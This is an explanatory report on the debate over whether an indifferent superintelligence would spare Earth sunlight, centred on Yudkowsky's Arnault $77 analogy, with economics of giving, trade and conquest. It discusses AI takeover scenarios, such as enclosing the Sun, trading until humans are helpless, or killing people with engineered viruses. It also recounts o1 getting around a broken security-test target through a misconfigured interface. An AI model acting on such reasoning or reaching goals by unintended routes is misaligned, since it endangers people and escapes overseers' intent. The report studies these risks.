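# Would a superintelligence spare humans a little sunlight? The billionaire-charity analogy

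## The claim that the solar system is big enough for everyone

The billionaire-charity analogy is a short argument in the debate over the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. It addresses whether a machine far more powerful than humans, and indifferent to them, would leave them alive because doing so would take almost none of its resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, argued in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that it would not. He compared the hope to expecting $77 from Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, because Arnault has $170 billion. Critics answered that billionaires do give money away, and the dispute has since spread into economics, philanthropy and the psychology of giving.

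In this debate, a superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human or human institution at nearly every task. A misaligned AI has goals that its makers or humanity would not want it to have, and "alignment" is the work of preventing that. A misaligned AI need not be malicious. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares (2023) repeats Yudkowsky's old line that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are "made of atoms which it can use for something else". The question is therefore whether an indifferent AI would spare humans, which means leaving them alive with what they need to live, whatever the motive.

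Above all, humans need sunlight. The Sun is also by far the largest supply of energy within reach of anything that starts out on Earth. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilization might surround its star with collectors, and a hypothetical swarm or shell that captures nearly all of the Sun's light is now called a Dyson shell. The collectors would give off waste heat as infrared radiation, which could still warm a planet outside the shell, but the planet would have no daylight, and plants cannot live on waste heat. To keep Earth's surface alive, the shell's builders would have to leave a gap that let sunlight reach it. The gap would be very small, because the fraction of the Sun's output that falls on Earth, called the sunlight share, is about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

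A machine might want nearly all of a star's energy mostly because energy helps with almost any goal. An AI set on proving theorems can run more computers with it, and an AI set on guarding a single vault can build more defences. Yudkowsky admits that his case depends on an unstated step, that at least one superintelligence will push hard enough to take all the sunlight and not settle for a few gigawatts. One reason he gives is commercial. If a company's AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider that a failure and build another. Another reason is technical. If training leaves an AI with a jumble of goals, and even one of them has no upper limit, every extra unit of energy is worth something to it. His evidence from a real system is weaker. In a security test, OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to break into a computer that had failed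 to start. It found a misconfigured control interface, launched a fresh copy of the target and had that copy print the answer. This shows persistence within a task, which is very different from seeking all of a star's energy. The commercial reason seems stronger, since it requires only one AI to be ambitious.

### The size argument

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement whose members want technology, and AI in particular, to advance as fast as possible. Fortune (2023) names as one of its leaders Guillaume Verdon, a former quantum-computing engineer at Google who posts on X as "Beff Jezos". Yudkowsky was answering a post on X that used reasoning he describes as common among e/accs. The size argument, as this report calls it, is that the solar system is so large that Earth's resources are trivial to a superintelligence, which will therefore leave Earth alone.

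George Hotz, a programmer who founded the driver-assistance company comma.ai and welcomes rapid growth in AI, made a version of this claim to Yudkowsky in person on 15 August 2023, in a ninety-minute YouTube debate moderated by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Hotz said that if an AI came for his atoms, he would fight back with other people and AI of his own, and that the machine would rather go after easier targets such as Jupiter. He conceded that AIs might come back for humanity once they had enclosed the Sun and used up the other planets, but he saw little reason to worry until then.

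The size argument assumes that a superintelligence will have the resources of the whole solar system at its disposal, that Earth is a negligible part of those resources, and that an agent does not bother to take what is negligible to it. All the difficulty is in the third premise, which is about behaviour. The first two are about astronomy, and they are sound. Earth has about three millionths of the solar system's mass and an even smaller share of its sunlight.

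That premise has some merit. Taking resources requires effort, so a sensible agent starts with the source that requires the least. People don't attack ants to take what they have stored. Earth's metals lie in a deeper gravity well than an asteroid's, and eight billion people live on top of them and would object to losing them. An AI that only compared the effort involved might well begin elsewhere.

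But an AI that starts elsewhere in the solar system may still come for Earth's resources later. Soares had already addressed why an AI would not just mine asteroids instead. He argued that a truly indifferent AI would take Earth's energy if it were worth more than the effort of collecting it, even if the Sun held far more, because the AI can harvest both. The AI could also kill people without coming to Earth. If it enclosed the Sun for its own purposes, people would die even though it never wanted their atoms, and Hotz, who prefers to fight back, would have nothing to fight until the sunlight was already fading.

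This is a particular problem for Hotz, whose version of the argument is about delay. He guessed that the machines would run out of other material in about a thousand years. When Patel asked why they wouldn't kill people then, Hotz said that was a problem for future generations. Yudkowsky objected that exponential growth doesn't work like that, and a rough calculation supports him. The Moon, Mars, Mercury, the moons of Jupiter and the asteroid belt together have a mass of about 1.4 × 10²⁴ kilograms. That is about 1.3 billion times the mass of everything people have built (around 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms), or about thirty doublings. If the machines' industry doubled every 23 years or so, as today's world economy does, thirty doublings would take some 700 years, which is close to Hotz's guess. But in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, written the day after the debate under the name geohot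 (2023), Hotz predicted that work would gradually pass to machines that double about ten times faster, and he called an economy doubling every two years "awesome". At that two-year rate, thirty doublings would take sixty years.

A growing industry would probably use up the sunlight before the solar system's raw material, because collectors can be thin. A complete shell at Mercury's distance from the Sun, at one kilogram per square metre, would weigh a little over half as much as the Moon. The industry would reach that mass after about twenty-five doublings, with nearly all the other material untouched. This is not a forecast, since nobody knows how fast such an industry could grow or whether it would keep growing steadily. But the faster one expects AI to develop, the less time a big solar system provides, and people who rely on the size argument tend to expect, or at least want, fast development.

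The size argument is still appealing because, if it worked, people would be safe whatever the AI wanted, since they would be too small to bother with. Nobody would have to work out how to give a superintelligence a reliable concern for human beings, which nobody yet knows how to do and many researchers doubt anyone will work out in time. According to Yudkowsky, the post he was answering rejected the idea that this kind of alignment is possible and based its case for safety on the size of the solar system alone.

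A more modest idea survives most of these objections. The economics writer Noah Smith, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025), proposes speeding up the development of outer space so that humans and AIs compete less over scarce resources. Space is much more hostile to human bodies than to robots and computers, so humans and AIs might come to want different places. Smith offers this as an addition to alignment, whereas the e/acc version relies on room alone to prevent conflict. More room makes conflict less likely if the AI has some reason, even a weak one, to avoid it.

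### The dispute from 2022 to 2024

By the time Yudkowsky posted his thread, his own circle had been arguing about this for about two years, mostly on LessWrong, the forum he founded in 2009 to discuss rationality and AI. In October 2022 Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, on whether an AI would have bargaining or strategic reasons to treat people well.

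A question close to the size argument came up in early 2023, in a follow-up Q&A for the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, a questioner asks why an AI couldn't just leave Earth, go somewhere more interesting and ignore us. Yudkowsky replied that it could if it wanted to, but that consuming the energy on Earth's surface on the way out would let it start colonizing the universe slightly earlier. Soares published *But why would the AI kill us?* in April 2023, writing that none of its points was particularly new and that he was collecting them because he had repeated them aloud so often. He added *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* at the end of May.

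Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, objected in a comment under that last post. He argued that an AI might well care slightly about what weak creatures want, and that this could be enough for it to spare them. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about half. Soares replied at length in the same thread. Hotz and Yudkowsky held their debate that August, and the argument then paused for about a year, with neither side having changed its position much.

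In September 2024 Yudkowsky posted his thread about the Sun and Bernard Arnault on X, and by the 23rd a copy was on LessWrong with his permission. Some commenters complained that he had picked an easy target and had not addressed Christiano's objection. Others replied that it is fine to refute one bad argument at a time. On 24 September, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* reprinted most of the exchange between Christiano and Soares on LessWrong, because its author thought the question was unresolved and the original participants were tired of arguing with each other.

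*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* followed on 29 September, and *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, which discusses the economics of trade, followed on 30 September. Writers on LessWrong were still linking to Yudkowsky's essay in spring 2026, in posts on topics including economic efficiency and political autonomy.

### The dictator game

Much of the dispute over Arnault is about how people treat others who have no power over them. Economists study this with a standard experiment called the dictator game. One person receives a sum of money, often around ten dollars, and decides alone how to split it with another person, usually an anonymous stranger. The game has only one round, and the recipient cannot refuse, retaliate or return the favour, so a player who cared only about money would keep all of it.

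Most players give some of the money away. Christoph Engel, a legal scholar and experimental economist at the Max Planck Institute in Bonn, pooled more than a hundred published experiments in a 2011 meta-study. On average, the dictators gave away about 28 percent of the money. About 36 percent gave nothing, roughly one in six split the sum equally, and about one in twenty gave away everything.

Both of the main figures bear on the size argument. Nearly two thirds of players gave something to a stranger with nothing to gain by it, so people with all the power in a situation are often generous. Yet the players who gave nothing could usually have given a small fraction of the sum, and did not do even that. For more than a third of the people in these experiments, the low price of a token gift was not a sufficient reason to make one. (The smallest gift the rules allow is still an enormous share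 of the pot compared with 4.5 parts in ten billion, so the experiments cannot settle what people would do at that price.)

Engel's averages combine experiments with different designs. In some, half of the subjects are dictators from the start, while in others everyone makes a decision and chance later picks whose decision counts. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a public catalogue of replication attempts, records one check of Engel's meta-study, by Zhang and Ortmann in 2014, who found it robust with one important exception. Engel had reported that letting the dictator also take money from the other player, as a few experiments do, makes no statistically significant difference to giving. Zhang and Ortmann found that people who are free to take give substantially less.

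## The $77 analogy: its arithmetic, its logic and its intended scope

The $77 in Yudkowsky's analogy is the sunlight share applied to Arnault's fortune. To work out the share, imagine a sphere centred on the Sun whose surface passes through Earth. Its radius, d, is Earth's distance from the Sun, about 150 billion metres, and all of the Sun's light crosses its surface, which has an area of 4πd². Earth intercepts the light that crosses a disc of area πR², where R is Earth's radius, about 6.4 million metres. The fraction that lands on Earth is therefore

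πR² / (4πd²) = ¼ × (R/d)² = ¼ × (6.4 × 10⁶ / 1.5 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.55 × 10⁻¹⁰

and that fraction of $170 billion is a little over $77. Yudkowsky gives the sum as $77.18 because he used 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰, a figure he got from OpenAI's o1. A LessWrong commenter redid the calculation with the exact formula for the patch of a sphere that Earth covers and got 4.55 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the model had its arithmetic right.

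Yudkowsky writes that a gap in the Dyson shell would reduce the superintelligence's income by the share of sunlight that Earth receives, but he compares this with a share of Arnault's $170 billion fortune, which is a stock of wealth. If Arnault's money earned five percent a year, or $8.5 billion, the same share of his income would be about $3.87 a year, and he would have to keep paying it for as long as Earth needed light. At that return, $77 is about enough to fund those payments forever, so giving up a fixed share of the income costs the same share of the fortune. However, Arnault could give the $77 once, while a superintelligence would have to keep sparing Earth every year, whatever else it came to want.

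The share also counts only the light that lands on Earth, and a builder might have to give up more than that. Because the Sun is much wider than Earth, a single shell at Mercury's distance would need a gap wide enough for the Sun's whole face to be visible from Earth, and most of the light going through the gap would miss Earth. By a rough calculation, the gap would let out about 14 millionths of the Sun's output, which on Arnault's scale is $2.3 million. The builders could recover nearly all of it with more collectors farther out, so $77 is the least that full sunlight can cost. The gap would also have to follow Earth around its orbit. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth does, so each one would have to fold up or turn edge-on as it passed between Earth and the Sun.

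Another commenter pointed out that a shell inside Earth's orbit would give off waste heat, by default sending Earth about as much energy in infrared as the Sun now sends in light. With a gap left open for sunlight, Earth would receive both. Twice the heat would raise the average temperature by something like fifty degrees Celsius, unless the builders directed the infrared elsewhere or shaded Earth from it. The commenter thought that even this would take few extra resources, which seems right, but the builders would have to design the shell with Earth in mind, not just leave off a panel.

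Other ways of counting make the cost much smaller. One commenter objected that a superintelligence would have the rest of the reachable universe as well as the Sun, which lowers the true share by a factor of 10²⁰ or so. And people could live on far less than Earth's present sunlight. A human body runs on about 100 watts, Yudkowsky notes, so eight billion of them need 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. (Growing their food under that sunlight takes much more, because crops store only a percent or so of the light that falls on them.)

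| What the AI gives up | Share of its energy | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Light through the gap in a single shell at Mercury's distance | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | $2.3 million |
| Light that lands on Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| Power for eight billion human bodies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.04 cents |
| Light that lands on Earth, if the AI has the reachable universe | about 5 × 10⁻³⁰ | less than 10⁻¹⁸ dollars |

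The amounts differ enormously, and Yudkowsky's argument would work equally well with any of them.

### Why a small cost can still be too much

Without Arnault, the argument has three premises:

1. The AI gains something from every extra unit of energy.
2. Leaving a gap for Earth costs it some energy.
3. Nothing it wants is served by humans living.

If the AI does whatever gets it the most of what it wants, it leaves no gap for sunlight to reach humans. The third premise rules out practical reasons for keeping humans alive as well as affection for them. If humans had something to sell the AI, or could damage it, keeping them alive would serve something it wants, and the premise would be false.

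A simple inequality shows how the premises fit together. Let C be what the AI loses, by its own standards, when it leaves the gap, and let V be what it gains, by the same standards, when humans live. It spares them only if

V > C

The first two premises make C greater than zero, and the third makes V equal to zero. The condition then becomes 0 > C, which is false for every positive C. Adding more planets and stars makes C smaller, but it stays positive. This is Yudkowsky's whole case against the size argument, and it is valid.

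If an AI already cares a little about people, so that V is above zero, the size of the solar system does matter, and it may matter a great deal. Suppose the AI values all of the Sun's energy at 1 and every unit of it equally, so that C is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. It would leave the gap if it valued human survival at one billionth, which is about twice C, but not if it valued it at one ten-billionth. A commenter made the same distinction in dollars, saying that an AI might be willing to pay $1 for your survival, but that won't help you if your survival costs more. Christiano's objection, that an AI might care slightly about weak creatures, is about V, while the e/acc version is only about C.

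Strictly, C should also account for the work of collecting the light. If the last few collectors took more effort to build than their energy was worth, an indifferent AI would leave them out, and Earth would keep its daylight by luck. That seems unlikely here, because the gap would have to move with Earth and the collectors would have to get out of the way, so a shell with no gap is probably simpler to build.

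This leaves the third premise, which is much stronger than it looks. It requires an AI that gets nothing at all from human survival, and a misaligned AI might get something. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) makes a version of this point against a wider family of arguments, which rest on the idea that some means, such as money, energy and power, help with nearly any goal. He grants that power would help many agents get what they want, but says this doesn't show that they will seek it, let alone that they will seek it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help with many of his own goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

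In terms of the inequality, Thorstad's V is greater than zero. He and Yudkowsky could agree on all the algebra and still disagree about AI, because they differ on whether the AI we build will have any scruples. Thorstad also points out that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned without being dangerous. Yudkowsky's conclusion holds for superintelligences that "don't care about you". In his follow-up he extends it to superintelligences that are not aligned, and this broader version holds only if "not aligned" means completely indifferent, or so nearly indifferent that V is below C.

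*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a related objection, that such scenarios tend to involve an agent with one overriding goal. Humans have many values, often inconsistent ones, and language models get most of theirs from what humans have written. If that is right, a V of exactly zero would be rather a coincidence. However, Yudkowsky also starts from a jumble of goals when he argues that the AI can always use more energy. Both inferences seem reasonable, and they are compatible. The more goals an AI has, the more likely it is that sunlight would serve some goal and that some goal concerns people. But the AI could slightly dislike people, which would make V negative, and even a slight liking could fall short of C. We therefore can't infer that humans would live from the AI having many goals unless we know what those goals are.

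### Would it want the last unit of energy?

The first premise, that the AI always gains from more energy, can also fail. A superintelligence might take a few gigawatts and stop. Besides the commercial reason and the jumble of goals, Yudkowsky has a more technical reason to doubt that it would stop. An AI that settles for "good enough" has no objection to building a second AI that never settles, since that result is also good enough. *On Eating the Sun*, an essay that predicts that machines will largely take the Sun apart within 10,000 years, argues that when several agents compete without coordinating, the ones with more machines and computers have the advantage, so an agent that stops early falls behind. None of this proves that every AI would want more energy. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) counts a goal as convergent if an agent with randomly chosen final goals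 would more likely than not pursue it. A tendency of this kind is enough for Yudkowsky's argument, which needs only one superintelligence that doesn't stop.

Yudkowsky's examples of machines that don't give up are o1, which found a way around the broken target in its security test, and the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish has no feelings about its pawns but defends them as part of searching for winning moves, and Yudkowsky argues that a version that gave up a pawn or two once its win was certain would be no simpler to build. Commenters answered with programs that play carelessly when they are ahead. HexHex, which plays the board game Hex, doesn't try to finish won games quickly, and its developers found that penalizing slow wins either had no effect or made it play worse. Researchers beat the strong Go program KataGo by getting it to pass too early in positions it was winning. AlphaGo,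 playing against itself, often gives up points near the end and wins by half a point, the smallest possible margin, although one commenter had heard that Go programs trained to maximize the margin are vicious. The difference seems to depend more on what a program is meant to maximize than on its skill. Extra points are worth something only if the margin counts, so the first premise fails for a program whose only goal is to win. These examples weaken Yudkowsky's claim that tenacity comes with ability. They give Earth less hope than they might seem to, though, because the points one player wastes in Go go to the opponent, while energy that a superintelligence wastes won't reach Earth unless the waste happens to leave a gap that lets sunlight through to it.

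The example of o1 has a similar weakness. One commenter noted that restarting a broken service is an expected move in a hacking contest, and thought it would be fairly easy to train a model to give up when its users would want it to. Businesses may prefer such a model, since most would rather hear why a goal is out of reach than have an AI achieve it by some alarming route. Yudkowsky anticipates this objection. He says AI companies are promising to cure cancer and aging, and doubts that an easygoing AI could do that. He may be right, but that would only show that the AI persists at a task. The arguments from competition and from a goal with no upper limit support the premise better than either Stockfish or o1 does.

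### What Yudkowsky said the analogy was for

Many readers of the thread took it as a claim about Arnault's character, or as a complete case for doom, and Yudkowsky added a follow-up as "a final effort to spell things out". He wrote that he was refuting only one bad argument, that building a superintelligence is safe because the solar system is so large. He meant that a powerful mind will not, by default, give up even a small fraction of its wealth for a goal it has no interest in. He was not suggesting that Arnault, who does give to charity, has never done any good.

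Yudkowsky goes on to say that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to. Whether he would depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on his $170 billion. Yudkowsky has far less money and could also spend $77 on a Lego set if he wanted to. This is the inequality again in everyday terms, since the price of a Lego set matters only if someone wants one.

The follow-up also considers an AI that is merely wasteful. Suppose Arnault spent $77 on one random thing after another until his money ran out. He could pay for about 2.2 billion things, but there are far more possible things to spend $77 on, so he would be very unlikely to hit on any particular one. If he picked only from the eight billion or so people alive, never the same one twice, you would have a better than one in four chance of getting your $77. Yudkowsky counts everything the money could buy, which is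 the better comparison for an AI with no special interest in people. An AI that spent at random on that scale would be about as unlikely to spare Earth as Arnault would be to give you $77 when choosing among all those things.

He makes the same point with his figure of 800 gigawatts, the power needed to keep everyone's body running. If someone did find a way to make a superintelligence care about humanity, he argues, the solar system wouldn't need to be large, because 800 gigawatts is a tiny part of the sunlight that falls on Earth alone. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on the solar system's size instead of alignment. It goes a little too far if he means that size never helps, because how much an AI needs to care depends on how much energy it has. An AI that cared only very slightly might spare the energy for people's survival if it had a whole star's output, but not if it had only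 a single planet's.

Yudkowsky seems to have anticipated the objection that billionaires do give to charity. According to one commenter, an earlier version of the argument on Twitter used Bill Gates and addressed his philanthropy directly. Gates gives money away, but for his own purposes and according to his own values, and he won't give it to you in particular. In that version Yudkowsky was already frustrated that people would fixate on the charity and miss the point, and he later switched to Arnault. The commenter thought the paragraph about Gates was pretty good and should have stayed in, which is probably right. Gates is well known for giving, so a reader has to ask what he gives to and why, and that is the question about V. Arnault is less famous for giving, so the analogy reads more smoothly, but readers who look up his donations may think they have refuted it.

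### The complaint about the title and the tone

Much of the dispute on LessWrong was about the post's title. The person who copied the thread over first suggested "Bernard Arnault won't give you $77". Yudkowsky told them to state directly that a superintelligence would not leave a little sunlight for Earth. One commenter objected that many people on the forum, including the commenter, think a superintelligence would probably not kill everyone, for reasons not covered in the post, and that someone who read only the title would think Yudkowsky had answered them. Another proposed adding the word "unaligned". Someone other than the poster eventually changed the title to one that Yudkowsky seemed fine with, and called it better than the old one, though not their own top choice. The new title begins with the statement that the Sun is big, which at least hints at the argument Yudkowsky disputes,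 but the rest is still an unqualified prediction.

The more serious version of the complaint is about Yudkowsky's choice of opponent. One critic agreed that superintelligences that don't care about people obviously won't spare them. But the critic wrote that one should argue against the best case for an idea, and that 3,000 words against people who misunderstand trade don't show that a superintelligence will kill everyone if there are better reasons why it might not. The critic added that if Yudkowsky keeps his public arguments simple by leaving out inconvenient replies, readers who want the truth will reasonably give his words less weight. Another commenter saw a double standard. Yudkowsky complains about people who conclude that AI is safe because they have refuted one argument for danger, but the commenter thought he was making the same mistake when he refuted one argument for safety.

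His defenders answered by breaking his position into steps: people will build a superintelligence, it won't value humans for their own sake, and it will kill them. The thread is about getting from the second step to the third. Someone who thinks the AI would value humans is disputing the second step, not the thread's argument. Yudkowsky says the discussion goes around in a circle unless people stay with one step until they have settled it. When he argues that a big solar system won't save anyone, people reply that the AI will love us like parents, and he expects that if he had started with parental love, they would have replied that the solar system is big.

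That is a fair description of how people argue online, and the defence reads the text correctly. The thread's last lines apply only to superintelligences that don't care, and the follow-up identifies the argument being refuted. It is legitimate to refute a bad argument that many people believe, even if better ones exist. But the defence doesn't cover the title, which drops the condition, and far more people see a title than a follow-up thread. Adding "unaligned" would have helped, though by Thorstad's point about green tea even that claims too much. "Indifferent" would have been accurate.

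The tone made matters worse. Yudkowsky calls people who misapply a rule of economics "midwits". One commenter asked for less of this on the forum, while another found blunt writing easier to take in than polite writing. A third objected more to the method than to the rudeness, and said that essays from Yudkowsky's institute typically use analogies and foolish imaginary opponents instead of premises that a reader can check. Yudkowsky does give such premises, but mostly in the follow-up, and by then many readers had already started arguing about Bernard Arnault, the billionaire in the analogy.

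## Selling instead of asking: the cookie argument

Asking Arnault for $77 is asking for a gift, but he could buy something from a person he doesn't care about. Similarly, if humans had something to sell, an AI with no concern for them might still leave them their sunlight in exchange. In the inequality V > C, trade would raise V, which is what the AI gains when humans live.

Yudkowsky compares this plan to getting $77 from Arnault by selling him an Oreo cookie. Even if Arnault values the cookie at more than $77, he won't pay you that much for it, because he can buy a whole packet for a few dollars. The price a seller can charge depends on the buyer's cheapest alternative as well as on how much the buyer wants the item.

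A superintelligence's most efficient alternative to hiring people would often be to do the work itself. If people offered to work in exchange for Earth's sunlight, the AI would compare their work with what it could produce from the same sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if the humans' work turned out to be better. That is hard to dispute, because an AI that understood how people did the job could at least copy them.

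One commenter on his thread suggested something Arnault couldn't buy elsewhere. An AI has only one parent civilization, and if it met other superintelligences, they might judge it by how it had treated its makers. The commenter compared sparing humans to storing an inherited work of art for a dollar a year in case a buyer turns up. This avoids the problem with the cookie, but the buyer is hypothetical, and another commenter called the idea a version of Pascal's wager.

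### Freedonia and Sylvania

Anyone who has taken an economics course may object that you can profit from trade without being the best at anything. This is the theory of comparative advantage, which the English economist David Ricardo published in 1817. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Freedonia is better at making both.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
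|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Hours to make 30 of each alone | 26 | 50 |
| What it makes if they trade | 15 hotdogs, 60 buns | 45 hotdogs |
| Hours it works if they trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia sends 30 buns and gets 15 hotdogs back, so both countries end up with 30 of each and both work less. The trade works because the countries give up different numbers of buns to make a hotdog. Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it spends on one hotdog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5 in the time it spends on one. Both gain at any exchange rate between those two, and here they trade two buns per hotdog.

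By the same reasoning, an AI that was better than people at everything would still be better by a wider margin at some tasks, and it could leave people the tasks where its lead was smaller. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* (2026) makes the hopeful case that because computing power is scarce, machines will have to specialize and people will keep the work that needs judgment, physical presence and improvisation.

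The calculation is correct, but it assumes that Sylvania will still be there tomorrow. The LessWrong writer Sherrinford examined this assumption in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024), a reply to Yudkowsky's thread. In Ricardo's example, England needs 220 hours to make one unit of cloth and one of wine, and Portugal needs 170. Either country can refuse to trade and go on supplying itself, so neither will accept a deal that makes it worse off. Sherrinford then imagines an evil twin of Ricardo, in whose example England conquers Portugal. The dictator of England would still want each place to do what it is relatively good at, but would also decide whether the Portuguese got any of the wine.

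Suppose the hours in Yudkowsky's table are units of sunlight, and Sylvania has 50 of them. Trading saves Freedonia one unit. Taking all of Sylvania's sunlight would give Freedonia 50 units, enough for another 57 hotdogs in buns. Freedonia gains from trade, but it gains more from conquest unless the war uses up at least 49 units.

Sherrinford uses this distinction to correct a claim in Yudkowsky's thread that Ricardo's law doesn't say Europe could get richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land. The law does imply that, but it doesn't rule out Europeans getting even richer by taking the land, which is what they did.

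### What happened to the horses

Yudkowsky's other example is that comparative advantage did not save horses from the glue factory once cars arrived. The example predates his thread. When Econlib (2010) ran a post on the benefits of trade, a reader named Vladimir asked why most horses hadn't benefited. The economist Tyler Cowen asked his own readers a similar question in Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012).

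Horses still had a comparative advantage after the tractor arrived, because there was always some job at which a horse compared least badly with an engine. But once a horse's best job earned less than the cost of its hay, its stable and the farmer's time, the farmer was better off without it. According to a commenter on Sherrinford's post, the number of horses in the United States fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959. It has since recovered to about 6.65 million, mostly, the commenter suspects, because people enjoy riding. The commenter also says that horses didn't go to the glue factories, but according to a passage that Cowen quotes, many were slaughtered for their meat.

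Sylvania is safer than a horse because it can turn down a bad offer and feed itself with 50 hours of work. A horse owns no pasture, so it has no such fallback. For anyone in that position, comparative advantage guarantees useful work, but not enough pay to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the same point about human workers. The theory shows how to divide tasks to produce the most, but the market price of labour can still be too low. About a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished today, even though they all have a comparative advantage in something.

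People may not be much like horses. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* that human work would keep its value, and he answered readers' questions about horses in a sequel, *What About The Horses?* (2025). He argues that an engine could replace a horse almost completely, while AIs and humans are less interchangeable. He adds that people, unlike horses, can use new tools, and that people own the AIs and will spend some of the profits on things other people make. The ownership argument may well be right for AIs that stay under human control, but it doesn't apply to a superintelligence that nobody controls.

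The point about tools is also weaker than it looks. *Wages under superintelligence* argues that if a superintelligence gets more out of each unit of capital than people do at every task, people will be priced out of the market for capital. A driver earns a good wage partly because of the truck. If an AI can earn more with the truck, it will outbid the driver for it. One way to write this down is to let f(k) be what a worker produces with an amount k of equipment, and r the rent on each unit of equipment. The most an employer can afford to pay the worker is then

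w = f(k) − rk, at whichever k makes this largest

If every unit of equipment adds less than r to what the worker produces, the best choice is to use no equipment (k = 0), and the wage falls to f(0), what the worker can earn without it. According to the essay, this can happen even while total capital is growing quickly, because the AIs' demand for capital keeps the rent high. Its proposed remedy is redistribution or some other political reform.

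Econlib's optimism, which rests on computing power being scarce, has a similar problem. That scarcity does leave some jobs for people, because an AI that is busy with one task can't do another. But if computing is scarce because energy is scarce, AIs and farmers will bid for the same sunlight, and food will become more expensive.

This suggests that humans shouldn't count on selling their labour. They could do much better as owners. If the AI respected human claims to Earth and its sunlight, people wouldn't have to sell it anything, since they could farm as they do now. They could also rent out deserts. So the argument about trade becomes an argument about whether a superintelligence would have any reason to respect human property.

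### When taking costs more than it yields

One commenter on Yudkowsky's thread pointed out that workers often earn more than $77 from billionaires, and that countries with almost no army live undisturbed beside much stronger ones. The commenter's explanation is that war usually costs more than trade, so people who want something from others usually pay for it, even if they aren't generous. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, which has no army, but even a cheap occupation would cost more than it brought in.

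Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, had made a similar prediction in April 2024 in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He expected AIs with goals of their own to seek legal rights, get jobs and trade their labour for property rather than overthrow human institutions by force. In a later comment, he wrote that seeking resources helps with almost any goal, but he did not think this was true of seeking them by predation.

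The commenter on the thread counts three costs of killing people for what they have: they fight back, the law and its enforcers may step in, and everyone else, including other AIs, learns that you are dangerous to deal with. These costs belong in V. If T is what the AI earns by trading with humans and K is what a conflict would cost it, both counted over its whole future, then an indifferent AI leaves humans their sunlight when

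T + K > C

This is a good objection because it uses Yudkowsky's own logic against him. If killing people would cause the AI a small loss, that may be enough to save them, as long as the AI would gain even less by doing it.

C is tiny. At a return of five percent a year, all the light that will ever fall on Earth is worth about as much to the AI as 0.3 seconds of the Sun's full output. If a war with humanity delayed its Dyson shell by even one second, the AI would lose more than it gained. A more patient AI would accept a longer delay, because it would give more weight to the light that falls on Earth in the future. If it valued each of the next billion years equally, it would accept a delay of up to about five and a half months.

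Yudkowsky's defenders reply that an AI with a large enough lead would hardly have to fight. One of them describes a virus that spreads around the world before anyone has symptoms, or microscopic machines that enter people's blood and explode on a shared signal. The commenter who made the objection answers that such technology would probably arrive gradually and be available to many groups, so defences would improve along with it. The commenter adds that by then some people might have moved their minds onto computers, where a biological virus couldn't infect them. The defender replies that nobody has a theory of how quickly AI ability grows with investment, so nobody can rule out one system suddenly getting far ahead.

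Argument can't settle whether human defences would keep up with a superintelligence. Even if they did for a while, the AI could trade peacefully as long as people were able to hurt it, then take the sunlight once they no longer could. It would also have to consider the risk that people, if left alone, might build another superintelligence to compete with it, and that risk seems to matter much more than a one-second delay.

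The comparison with Costa Rica has another weakness. Much of a modern country's wealth comes from the skill of its people, which an invader can't easily take. Another commenter similarly attributed the present peace partly to skilled labour being expensive and resources being relatively cheap. Superintelligence would reverse this, because anyone with the hardware could have as much labour as they liked, and resources would be the bottleneck. The Aztecs, whom *On owning galaxies* mentions, might then be a better comparison. They had plenty of gold but weaker weapons than the Spanish, who took the gold.

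### Could AIs agree to stop paying?

Much of K might come from other AIs, because an AI that robbed humans might frighten its trading partners even if the humans were helpless. Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that if a group of AIs seized what humans own, each would have to wonder whether it was next, and an economy in which everyone expects robbery produces very little. His example is Alaska, which has about $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily beat them in a civil war. They don't, perhaps partly because every other state would then feel less safe.

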